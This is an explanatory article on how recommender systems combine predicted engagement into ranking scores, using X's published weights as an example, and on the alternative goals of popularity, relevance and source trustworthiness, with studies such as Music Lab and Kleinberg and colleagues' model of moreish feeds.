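# What a recommender system should aim for in different services, and the legal limits on ranking by engagement

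## How a recommender system turns a goal into a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger collection. The items may be videos, posts, songs, products, news articles or courses, and they often appear in a personalised feed, which the system assembles for each user from data about that user. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, traces the technique to mid-1990s systems such as GroupLens. GroupLens asked readers of Usenet, the main discussion forum of the early internet, to rate messages with a single keystroke, then predicted which other messages each reader would rate highly. Few people will rate everything they read, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking. By the mid-2000s Google News based its recommendations on click histories. Most systems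 now rely on engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares.

Someone has to choose a recommender system's objective, the quantity its designers build it to maximize. Objectives differ between industries. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, reviewed 228 industrial papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that shops and travel sites mostly pursue sales, while news and music services pursue loyalty and time spent. A teaching service could instead aim for student learning. Whether it should is partly an ethical question, and the law on defamation, incitement and platform design limits the objectives a company may choose. Both the ethical and the legal questions depend on details of how the system works.

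### From a large stock to a short list

No system can examine every item closely for every user. Zou and Sun point out that a model would be useless in practice if it took minutes to return a better list. Operators therefore split the work into stages: a fast search that gathers candidates, one or two rounds of increasingly careful ranking, and a final re-ranking.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes these stages unusually visible to the public. When a user opens the feed, the system looks up whom the user follows and what the user has recently liked, replied to or shared. It then gathers candidate posts, taking recent posts by followed accounts from one store and finding posts by other accounts through a separate search. According to the description that X (2026) published with the code, this search uses one neural network to turn the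 user's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each post, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

A larger model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, or to mute its author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions per post. The system combines them into a single score and sorts the posts by it. It keeps the top 50 of a few thousand candidates and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because a final check for spam, violence and similar content will remove some of the 50.

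Sorting by score alone can make a poor list, since the ten best posts may all come from one author or repeat one story. Re-ranking adjusts the list to avoid this. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by about 0.44, with a floor of 0.25. It also takes a quarter off the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and moves similar posts apart. Other designs value the list as a whole. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026), a paper from the personal-finance service Intuit Credit Karma, multiplies each item's value by the probability that the user scrolls far enough to see it, and adds up the results. If a user has a one-in-five chance of leaving at each position, the item in third place counts for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its value. Yan and Li tested their method only on logged data, not with live users.

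### The score

The step that matters most for the choice of a goal is the one that turns many predictions into one number. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

score = Σ w_k · P(action k)

Here P(action k) is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this item, w_k is the weight on that action, and Σ means summing over all the actions. When the actions are ones such as clicks, likes and shares, the system orders items by the engagement it predicts from this user, which is called engagement-based ranking.

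Engineers can check the formula's predictions against what users went on to do, but they have to set the weights by judging what each action is worth. Logged behaviour can't show how many likes a reply ought to count for, so the goal enters the formula through the weights. Yan and Li describe each w_k in their system as a "manually specified business importance weight" that encodes preferences about the product. X's engineers write that they have removed every hand-engineered feature from their system and let a neural network learn relevance from behaviour. That is true of the predictions, but the weights are still explicit constants in a configuration file.

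Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights that X published on 13 August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, following the author 4, a reply 5, and copying the link to send it elsewhere 20. The negative weights were −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take that action, not a count of what other people have done, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Readers of the code soon concluded, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this.

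Suppose, for example, that a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.004% chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.025 to the score, the possible reply adds 0.05, and the possible report subtracts a little over 0.009. Reports carry an enormous weight, but this one is so unlikely that it offsets only about a third of what the like adds.

These figures also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, Mick put the weight on a like at 0.708 and reported that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, with three other values in between. When Twitter released an earlier version of its formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms often adjust their weights and that the published file had already changed once.

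X's use of such a sum is typical. *GRADE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes the prevailing industry practice as a fixed formula, typically a weighted sum or product of the predictions, which engineers tune by hand. *UniRec* (2026), which uses logs from Kuaishou's video feed, still includes the weighted sum among the standard baselines it compares its method against.

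Much current research tries to learn the weights instead of tuning them by hand. Hong and colleagues argue that using the same weights for everybody ignores what a person is doing at the moment, since a shopper who is browsing needs a different balance between clicks and purchases than one who is ready to buy. Their model therefore uses the user's history and search query to produce new weights for each request. It learns by trying several sets of weights and favouring those that earn more reward than the others. *UMRE* (2025) also learns weights for each user, by fitting the combined score to a reward signal.

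People still choose the goal when the system learns the weights. In the Kuaishou system, people decided that the reward would combine user feedback, such as clicks and purchases, with the model's own predictions and some hand-written rules. Learning the weights moves the judgement of what is valuable from the formula to the reward, and outsiders will find it harder to see there.

### Testing on live users

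Before an operator adopts a change, it normally runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to two groups, shows one group the existing ranking and the other the new one, and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups very probably comes from the change. A/B testing is so common that Zou and Sun used it to decide whether a paper counted as industrial work.

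The Kuaishou paper reports that, in the company's in-app marketplace, the learned weights raised the click-through rate by 0.595%, the conversion rate (the share of clicks that lead to purchases) by 1.193% and total orders by 1.568%. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, even a 1% improvement is worth a great deal of money, and Kuaishou adopted the system for all of its marketplace search.

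An A/B test shows only how a change affects the metric chosen for it. A test that counts orders will show whether people bought more, but not whether they were glad of it a month later. So the choice of metric, like the choice of weights, builds a goal into the system, and it may matter more. If engineers keep every change that raises watch time and drop every change that lowers it, then after enough rounds the system will be optimized for watch time, whatever goal the original weights were meant to serve.

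### Objective, proxy and constraint

Most of what people want from a recommender system is not directly recorded in the data, so designers use a proxy, a measurable substitute such as watch time. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable to the reader. Clicks do carry some information about value, but, as Partnership on AI observes, a headline can attract clicks without the article being valuable, which is what came to be known as clickbait.

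The gap between a measure and the goal it stands for tends to widen once people make the measure a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. X's treatment of replies is a recent example. In the August figures, a predicted reply earns a post ten times the weight of a like, and more between users who follow each other, which gives authors a reason to write posts that fish for replies. Authors learned to do this, and X had to correct for it. According to Mick, X has since begun to label such posts, and it describes the label as stopping predicted replies from counting towards their ranking, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch was on.

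Surveys sometimes provide a better proxy. Partnership on AI describes how YouTube asks some users how satisfied they are with its recommendations and Facebook asks whether a post was "worth your time". A model can learn to predict the answers, and the system then adds the prediction to the sum as another weighted term, since the formula's terms don't have to measure engagement.

Some requirements should be constraints rather than terms in a sum. A constraint is a condition every ranking must meet, however high it scores on the objective. The weight of −234 on reports is not a constraint, because a high enough predicted chance that the same viewer will reply to the post or share it can offset the penalty. X's filter for blocked accounts is a constraint, because it removes posts from anyone the user has blocked, however likely the user is to engage with them. Constraints can also vary with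 the setting. X applies stricter visibility rules to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the reasoning is that wrongly hiding a stranger's post does less harm than hiding something the user had asked to receive.

### One stock, three winners

In a hypothetical example, a service has three videos on the same subject and room for one at the top of the screen. It has predicted how likely a given user is to finish each video and how likely they are to share it. It has also estimated each video's learning gain, which is the improvement in what a person knows or can do, measured by a test before and after. A gain of 0.10 means ten percentage points on the test, and only people who finish the video get this gain.

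| Video | Chance of finishing | Chance of sharing | Learning gain if finished | Finish + 2 × share | Finish × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catchy clip | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.02 | **0.80** | 0.012 |
| Explainer | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Lecture | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.22 | **0.050** |

The same predictions can produce different rankings, depending on the objective and constraints. If the objective is engagement, with a share worth twice as much as a finish, the clip easily ranks first. If the objective is the expected learning gain from showing the video, the lecture ranks first, even though four in five viewers will give up on it. An operator who wants to lose fewer viewers might require every recommended video to have at least a 0.3 chance of being finished, which would exclude the lecture and put the explainer first.

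The clip ranks first under any positive weights on finishing and sharing because it leads on both. To rank something else first, the service has to add another signal, such as learning gain, which is harder to measure because it requires tests. A teaching service that skipped the tests and used completion as a proxy for learning would still put the clip first.

The service could instead add expected learning to the engagement score with a weight g, making the score finish + 2 × share + g × (finish × gain). The clip wins when g is below about 10.7, the explainer when g is between about 10.7 and 28, and the lecture when g is above 28. The weight sets how much engagement the service will trade for learning, and the table doesn't determine what it should be. The floor of 0.3 is equally open to dispute. At 0.15 the lecture would have stayed in and won, and at 0.45 only the clip would have been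 left.

At present the operator usually chooses these weights. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, ask why companies should get to decide, and present MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see how it ranks posts and change the ranking themselves. Such controls may improve, but platform staff at Partnership on AI's workshop reported that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust one, so nearly everyone keeps the default. Someone therefore has to choose the default weights, which raises the questions of who that should be and what would count as a good reason for one choice over another.

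## Popularity, relevance and trustworthiness as goals

A designer who does not want to rank by predicted engagement can choose an older goal, such as popularity, relevance or trustworthiness. Popularity is how often users as a whole have chosen an item, and a service measures it by counting downloads, sales or views. Relevance is how well an item meets a person's current need or answers their query. Measuring it requires someone to judge the match, or a model to predict that judgement. Trustworthiness is how far people can rely on an item or its source to be accurate, and assessing it requires checking the item or rating the source.

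An item's popularity at a given moment is the same for every user. Its trustworthiness is also the same for every user, but depends on the facts rather than on how many people have chosen the item. Predicted engagement differs from user to user, as does relevance, which also changes from hour to hour.

Many items do well or badly on all three goals, so the differences between the goals are clearest when they conflict. Riots broke out across the UK after the fatal stabbings in Southport, England, in July 2024. The UK government's *Watch this space*, a June 2026 consultation paper on media policy, blames recommendation algorithms for pushing misleading content to large audiences at the expense of authoritative information. Many people wanted news of the attack, so a false post about it could be both popular and relevant.

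A health page can also be relevant but unreliable. Suppose a parent searches for ways to treat a child's ear infection and finds a page that recommends garlic oil instead of seeing a doctor. The page is relevant because it addresses the parent's question, even though the parent needs a treatment that works. It is more useful to judge relevance and accuracy separately, because if relevance included accuracy, nobody could measure it without first checking the medical advice.

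An accurate article on pension rules, shown to a nineteen-year-old who opened the app for football highlights, is trustworthy but neither popular nor relevant. A news editor might still want to show it, because people sometimes need to know things they would not look for.

### Popularity and early luck

Popularity is the easiest of these goals to measure, and other people's choices are informative. If thousands of listeners have tried a song and kept it, a new listener has some reason to expect to like it. That reason is weaker if the earlier listeners chose the song because it was already popular.

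Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured how much weaker. They built a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them from a site popular with teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated each one from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

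The site assigned a fifth of the participants at random to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers could therefore compare how the same songs fared in eight groups that differed only by chance. They measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to these listeners without social influence, by its popularity in the independent condition.

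They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, with 7,149 people, the site displayed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, with 7,192 people, it displayed them in a single column. In the eight worlds, this column was a simple popularity ranking, with the most downloaded song at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, which is its downloads divided by all downloads:

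m_i = d_i / Σ d_k

They used these shares to calculate inequality and unpredictability. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between the shares of two songs drawn at random, divided by twice the average share. It rises from 0, when all songs do equally well, towards 1, when one song gets all the downloads. A song's unpredictability is the average gap between its shares in different worlds. If a song got 10% of downloads in one world, 2% in another and 3% in a third, the gaps would be 8, 7 and 1 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be about 5.3 points.

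In both runs, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition. The worlds also differed from one another more than two random halves of the independent group did. Both effects were larger in the second run, when the site sorted the songs by popularity. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

A popularity ranking therefore reflects both appeal and early luck. It can separate the very best items from the very worst, but it ranks those in between poorly, and a hit's lead exaggerates how much more people like it than the others. The median participant listened to only one song, so the position people noticed first probably mattered a lot. The second run can't separate the effect of seeing the download counts from that of a song's position on the page, but a service that ranks by popularity and displays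 its counts uses both.

Music Lab was a small and artificial market. Participants could not discuss the songs with one another and there was no advertising, so Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets. The share of female participants also differed between the two runs, from 36% in the first to 74% in the second, which complicates comparisons between the runs but not between conditions within each run.

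A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. It inverted the download counts shown to 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked popular and vice versa. Over time, most songs became as popular or unpopular as the false counts had made them look, so anyone who can fake early downloads or views has a good reason to do so.

Recommender systems can produce the same feedback without displaying any counts. A model learns from records of what people chose, and popular items dominate those records, so recommending them is a safe choice. The recommendations then lead more people to choose the same items. Researchers call this tilt towards already popular items "popularity bias". Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a music service that wants to avoid skipped tracks. Playing well-known artists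 works in the short term, but listeners may find it harder to discover new ones and may eventually leave. Jannach also cites studies of working systems. One found that sales became less diverse after a company introduced a recommender, and another found that a music-streaming site's recommender narrowed what people listened to.

One remedy for popularity bias is to re-rank each user's list so that its mix of hits and obscure items matches the user's history. A listener who has spent a third of their time on little-known bands would get about a third of their recommendations from such bands. Jannach and Abdollahpouri (2023), in *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems*, report that this reduces the bias for individuals but may do less to reduce it across a population of users. One likely reason is that most people's histories are already full of hits, some of which an earlier recommender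 chose for them, so matching those histories preserves much of the bias.

### Relevance without a query

The idea of relevance took its modern form in libraries, where a reader arrives with a question. In the 1960s the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his team at Cranfield, in England, assembled a fixed collection of documents and a set of questions, and had people judge which documents answered each question. The team could then score any search method on precision, the share of the documents it returns that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that it returns. If ten documents answer a question and a system returns eight documents, including six of those ten, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

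Web search still began with a user's query, but far too many pages matched it. When Google launched in 1998, it also counted the links between pages, on the theory that people link to pages they find worthwhile. Search engines have combined relevance with some form of endorsement ever since. But each search starts with a query, so a human judge can check whether a result matches it.

A feed has no search query, so the system has to infer what a user wants from past behaviour and perhaps the time of day. Someone who opens a video app may want to laugh, follow the news or learn how to fix a tap. Jannach describes the usual method as using noisy data to learn a function that predicts how relevant an item is to a user. In the 1990s researchers scored such predictions by their mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted rating and the one the user gave. If a system predicted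 four and three stars for two items, and the user gave them five and three, the error would be half a star. Researchers now care more about whether the best items come first. They usually test this by hiding some of a user's past choices and checking whether the system would have ranked them highly.

In a feed, relevance usually means similarity to what the user chose before. The records of those choices are largely engagement data, so a company can say it ranks by relevance while it predicts clicks. Even a perfect prediction may be of little use. Jannach gives the example of a system that recommends the new Star Wars film to a Star Wars fan. The prediction is almost certainly right, but the fan already knew about the film.

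A user's history can also point to several needs at once. Suppose 70% of what a user has watched is comedy and 30% is documentary. If the system ranks films one by one, it may rate every comedy as slightly more likely to please than any documentary, and so recommend only comedies. Jannach and Abdollahpouri describe calibration, which uses the same kind of re-ranking to match the user's usual mix of genres, in this case about three documentaries in ten films. Calibration can't identify which genre the user wants tonight, but it keeps both in the list.

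A service has less to guess when it can ask users what they want. A hotel site can let a traveller specify a room under $100 within five kilometres of the centre and, if no hotel qualifies, relax one of the conditions. Entertainment feeds rarely ask, partly because people open them without a definite need.

### Rating sources and rating items

A system that ranked only by relevance would still show the parent the garlic-oil page. To avoid that, a service needs to estimate trustworthiness, either item by item or source by source.

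Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* that professional fact-checkers, who work item by item, can't keep up because people can invent false stories much faster than anyone can check them. Fact-checkers never reach most of the stories, and they often reach the rest only after sharing has peaked. Warnings on a few stories may even lead readers to assume that somebody has verified the others.

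Rating sources takes far less work than rating articles, because there are many fewer of them and their reliability changes slowly. The drawback is that every article gets its publisher's score. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) describes a review in which scientists assessed the ten most popular health articles of 2018. Seven contained at least some misinformation, and three received very low ratings. Two of those three came from websites of dubious origin, but a source rating would probably not have flagged the third, a book excerpt in The Guardian.

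Larger groups of ordinary readers could rate single items faster than professionals can, but only if the task is quick. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* asked people to judge articles by their headline and opening alone. It excluded 299 of the 796 articles whose URLs came from Facebook because neither the headline nor the opening made a factual claim, so judging them would have required reading further.

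X's Community Notes system already adds corrections written by volunteers to individual posts. In *Trust the crowd*, Phan Vu and Saling (2026) randomly assigned 102 people to see either notes of this kind or corrections by experts. Both reduced people's confidence in false posts, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between them. The experiment also tested attaching corrections to posts rather than moving posts down a feed.

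### Asking users whom they trust

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its ranking would give priority to news publications that its users rated as trustworthy. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Helping Ensure News on Facebook Is From Trusted Sources* that the company had asked a representative sample of its US users two questions: whether they recognized a website, and how much they trusted it.

Many commentators expected readers to favour their own political side. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, tested this with two online samples of Americans, of 1,010 and 970 people. Participants rated 60 news sources: 20 mainstream outlets, 20 "hyperpartisan" sites that report real events in a misleading way, and 20 sites that publish invented stories. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the sources too. MIT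 News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average trust scores from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Invented-news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Supporters of both parties trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake-news sites, although the gap was about half as large among Republicans. When Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties' ratings equally, every mainstream outlet but one scored above every site in the other two groups. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the fact-checkers' ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

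That figure suggests that readers and fact-checkers agreed on finer distinctions than they did. Nieman Lab quotes Pennycook and Rand as explaining that the agreement came largely from both giving the worst sites very low scores, and reports much more disagreement over mainstream outlets alone. The correlation could reach 0.90 even if readers and fact-checkers agreed only on which 20 of the 60 sources belonged in the top group, and their scores within the top group and within the rest were unrelated. This would happen if the scores in each group had a standard deviation of about a sixth of the distance between the two groups' averages.

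The results therefore support using readers' ratings to demote the worst sources, for example by setting a minimum score, but give little support for using the ratings to rank respectable sources against each other.

Facebook's plan also differed from the method that worked in the study because it discarded the trust ratings of people who did not recognize a source. Pennycook and Rand found that this made the crowd much worse at telling good sources from bad, because people who have never heard of a site sensibly tend to distrust it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, only about 15% of respondents recognized the hyperpartisan sites and 9% the invented-news sites, and the people who recognized them trusted them far more. Suppose that 9 people in 100 know a hoax site and rate it 3.5, while the other 91 rate it 1.5. The average over everyone is about 1.7, but counting only those who know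 the site gives 3.5, which is higher than either party's score for mainstream outlets.

Facebook had a partial safeguard against this. In messages that appear in Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018), Mosseri defined a broadly trusted source as one trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits. A hoax site popular only with its fans should fail that test.

Readers might also answer dishonestly once their answers affect the ranking. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 984 Americans and told half of them that the results would go to Facebook and influence which sites it showed to more people. Those participants gave slightly more polarized ratings, but they were just as good at distinguishing mainstream sources from the others as participants who weren't told. This is good evidence about ordinary users who answer one survey, but weaker evidence about organized campaigns.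 To keep those out, a platform would have to invite raters itself instead of accepting votes from anyone.

By May 2018, Wang (2018) reported, Facebook was already ranking more trusted publishers higher and less trusted ones lower, and by August it had extended the system to India, Brazil and five European countries. It later listed "broadly untrusted" publishers among those it demoted. Press Gazette noted that Facebook did not disclose how it demoted publishers or how much their reach fell, so outsiders could not judge whether the system did any good.

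In March 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped using broad distrust of a publisher as a ranking signal, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. In July 2025 it removed 14 more guidelines, including those on sensationalist health content and unoriginal news articles. Outside the United States, Meta may still reduce the distribution of individual posts that its fact-checking partners rate as false, according to its *Our approach to misinformation*.

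### Authoritative sources on YouTube and Google

YouTube relies more on institutions and paid evaluators than on public surveys, and it gives trustworthiness more weight on some subjects than on others. In July 2021, days after President Biden accused social media of "killing people" with falsehoods about vaccines, YouTube said it would add panels to health videos identifying authoritative sources, such as accredited hospitals, and show selected videos more prominently when people searched for health terms (The Star, *YouTube revamps health videos as Biden chides social media*, 2021). YouGov reported that YouTube used guidance from the National Academy of Medicine, a US advisory body, to decide which sources were credible.

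YouTube's policy has outlasted Facebook's. YouTube's *Recommendations*, its public description of the system, states that YouTube gives more prominence to "high-quality voices" on news, personal finance, medicine and science. YouTube considers a channel's reputation when deciding how and to whom to show the channel's videos, and uses external evaluators to learn how an average viewer might see them. According to YouTube's help pages, this affects search results and the "Up next" panel for news events, and on subjects such as vaccines YouTube tries to bring up videos from experts, including public health institutions.

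Google's guidance for website owners describes a similar rule for web search. Google's systems give more weight to signs of expertise and trustworthiness on subjects that could affect a person's health, finances or safety. Raters who follow written guidelines help Google test whether its results meet that standard, but their scores do not directly change how individual pages rank.

These rules suit the ear-infection case well, because an unreliable answer could harm a child and medicine has recognized expert bodies whose judgement a company can rely on. They don't help with a search for a comedy sketch, which has no accuracy to rate. Neither company publishes the weights, and readers cannot tell from the companies' descriptions how often an authoritative video displaces one that viewers would have preferred.

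### Disputes over ranking by trust

The most common objection to ranking by trustworthiness is that someone has to decide which sources deserve trust, and nobody is well placed to do it. The Next Web quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as saying that the company was not comfortable making that decision and that outside experts would probably not solve the problem of objectivity. He left the decision to users instead.

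The UK proposal has revived the dispute, and this time the government would choose the rule. Ministers are exploring a law that would require social media platforms to make trustworthy news prominent. Press Gazette reported that ministers would first ask companies to act voluntarily. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UK weighs forcing platforms to make trusted news more visible*, the news made easier to find would include content from the BBC, ITV and Channel 4. Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) calls quality news extremely difficult to define and choosing the providers almost as tricky.

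Ranking by engagement does not avoid the problem, because ignoring trustworthiness is also a decision about how much it should count. Judgements of trust are also less arbitrary than the objection suggests. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally agreed closely. A platform could publish its criteria and draw on several groups of raters, so that no single group controls the result. This answers the charge of arbitrariness better than the worry about governments, which have an interest in how the news covers them.

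A service could try to avoid the choice by labelling sources and letting readers decide. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested this in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* by adding credibility labels to people's social feeds and search results. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. Labels respect users' choices but seem to do much less than a change in ranking could.

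Critics also argue that ranking by trust favours established outlets. When Pennycook and Rand combined the two parties' ratings, the most trusted sources were PBS, The New York Times, NBC, CBS and The Washington Post, all large and old. In Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018), Rand concedes that counting everyone's ratings keeps out bad sites but also good ones that few people know. YouTube makes a related complaint about the UK plan, according to *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026). The company warns that it might have to recommend certain news channels over independent creators' videos, which would reduce those creators' audiences and make its recommendations feel less personal.

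Rand would prefer to show raters a random sample of an unfamiliar site's articles before asking for a score. That would give a careful newcomer a chance, though he admits it would be slower and more expensive. A platform can also limit the damage by applying trust ratings only to subjects such as medicine and breaking news, or by using them only to demote the worst sources. A new outlet would then need to meet a minimum standard rather than outrank established outlets such as the BBC.

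A trusted source is not always accurate. Fox News scored 3.2 with Republicans and 2.4 with Democrats, but its accuracy doesn't depend on who rates it. Averaging across the parties reduces this partisan bias but doesn't correct errors that both sides share. The close match with fact-checkers is reassuring, but they also judge a source's general reputation and can't guarantee its next article, as the Guardian excerpt shows. A trust score is best used as a proxy for accuracy, and a check of the item itself should override it.

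The quality of the proxy may also vary by country. Rand told MIT News that his results concern the United States and might not hold where the press has been less free. If a government controls the best-known outlets, distrust of unfamiliar sources could push independent reporting down the feed.

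## Engagement: what it measures and when it misleads

On most large platforms, trust ratings only adjust a ranking based mainly on predicted engagement. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit first ordered posts by time or some other method, then switched to predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) explains why, drawing on a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Much of the public evidence it cites comes from leaked Facebook documents, so that evidence covers Facebook far better than its rivals.

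### The case for engagement

Engagement data are plentiful. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,386 people on three social networks for six months and recorded 84 million likes, shares and similar actions, but only 3,739 of them completed the final survey. A ranking model has to make predictions about millions of users and items, and no other kind of evidence covers so many of both.

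Engagement is also fairly hard to fake at scale. Anyone with enough accounts can inflate a download count, but a prediction that one user will like a post depends largely on that user's own past behaviour, which other people's bots can't change. Cunningham and colleagues note that people can still game engagement. One way is to provoke real reactions. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied content that drew high engagement.

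The main theoretical argument for ranking by engagement is that behaviour reveals what people want. Someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries and then watch comedy every night, and a service that followed the survey answer would bore them. In economics, a revealed preference is the one that a person's choices imply. A reflective preference is what the person would choose after careful thought. If the two usually match, ranking by engagement is a good way to serve users.

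Engagement ranking also improves retention, the share of users who keep coming back. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment, similar feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The standard feeds also used quality scores and many other terms, so these differences can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

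Some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. According to the workshop's participants, actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to be worth more than quick ones. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but that retention rose in the long run.

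### When longer sessions leave users worse off

Engagement is weakest as a guide to what people want when they do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

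They turn this into a mathematical model of a user scrolling through a feed. Two processes govern the user's choices. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The model has four parameters:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
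- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item tempts system 1 to go straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If an item tempts system 1, the user moves on to the next item without thinking about it. If it does not, system 2 decides whether to stay, and leaves if it has had enough. The session therefore ends at the first chance to leave after system 2 has lost interest. The expected number of items in a session, E[T], and the user's expected net benefit, E[S], are:

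E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted. The second covers the items the user sees afterwards, which bring no value and each reduce the user's benefit by W. System 2 anticipates the average outcome, so if the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The following worked example sets W at 1 and varies the other parameters. Figures are rounded.

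| Feed | v̄ | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More valuable items | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds double the session from five items to ten. One doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, and both would pass an A/B test on that metric. Making the items more valuable helps the user a great deal but doesn't lengthen the session, because v̄ does not appear in the formula for session length.

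The last two rows show how engagement can climb steadily and then collapse. At a moreishness of 0.90, the user sees nearly three times as many items as at the start and gets a tenth of the benefit, but still has a reason to come back. At 0.92, the user quits. A platform that tracked retention would therefore see the problem only after nearly all the benefit had gone.

Moreishness can benefit users, because content that tempts people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v̄ rises with p, from 3 when p is 0 towards 4 as p approaches 1, while q stays at 0.8. The user benefits most when p is about 0.55, which gives a session of about six items. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.94, when the user sees nearly twenty items and gains nothing.

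Engagement and welfare both rise when a change makes the user's interest last longer without making the items less valuable or more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the most engagement differs from the feed that is best for the user, it either is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

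They also show that maximizing engagement does users little harm if no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if every item has a value between 2.9 and 3.1, p never exceeds 0.05, and the best session for the user has about five items, the user loses at most about 1.2 units of value out of roughly 10 when the platform maximizes engagement. The result depends on the available content, so a platform could rely on engagement for one kind of material and not for another.

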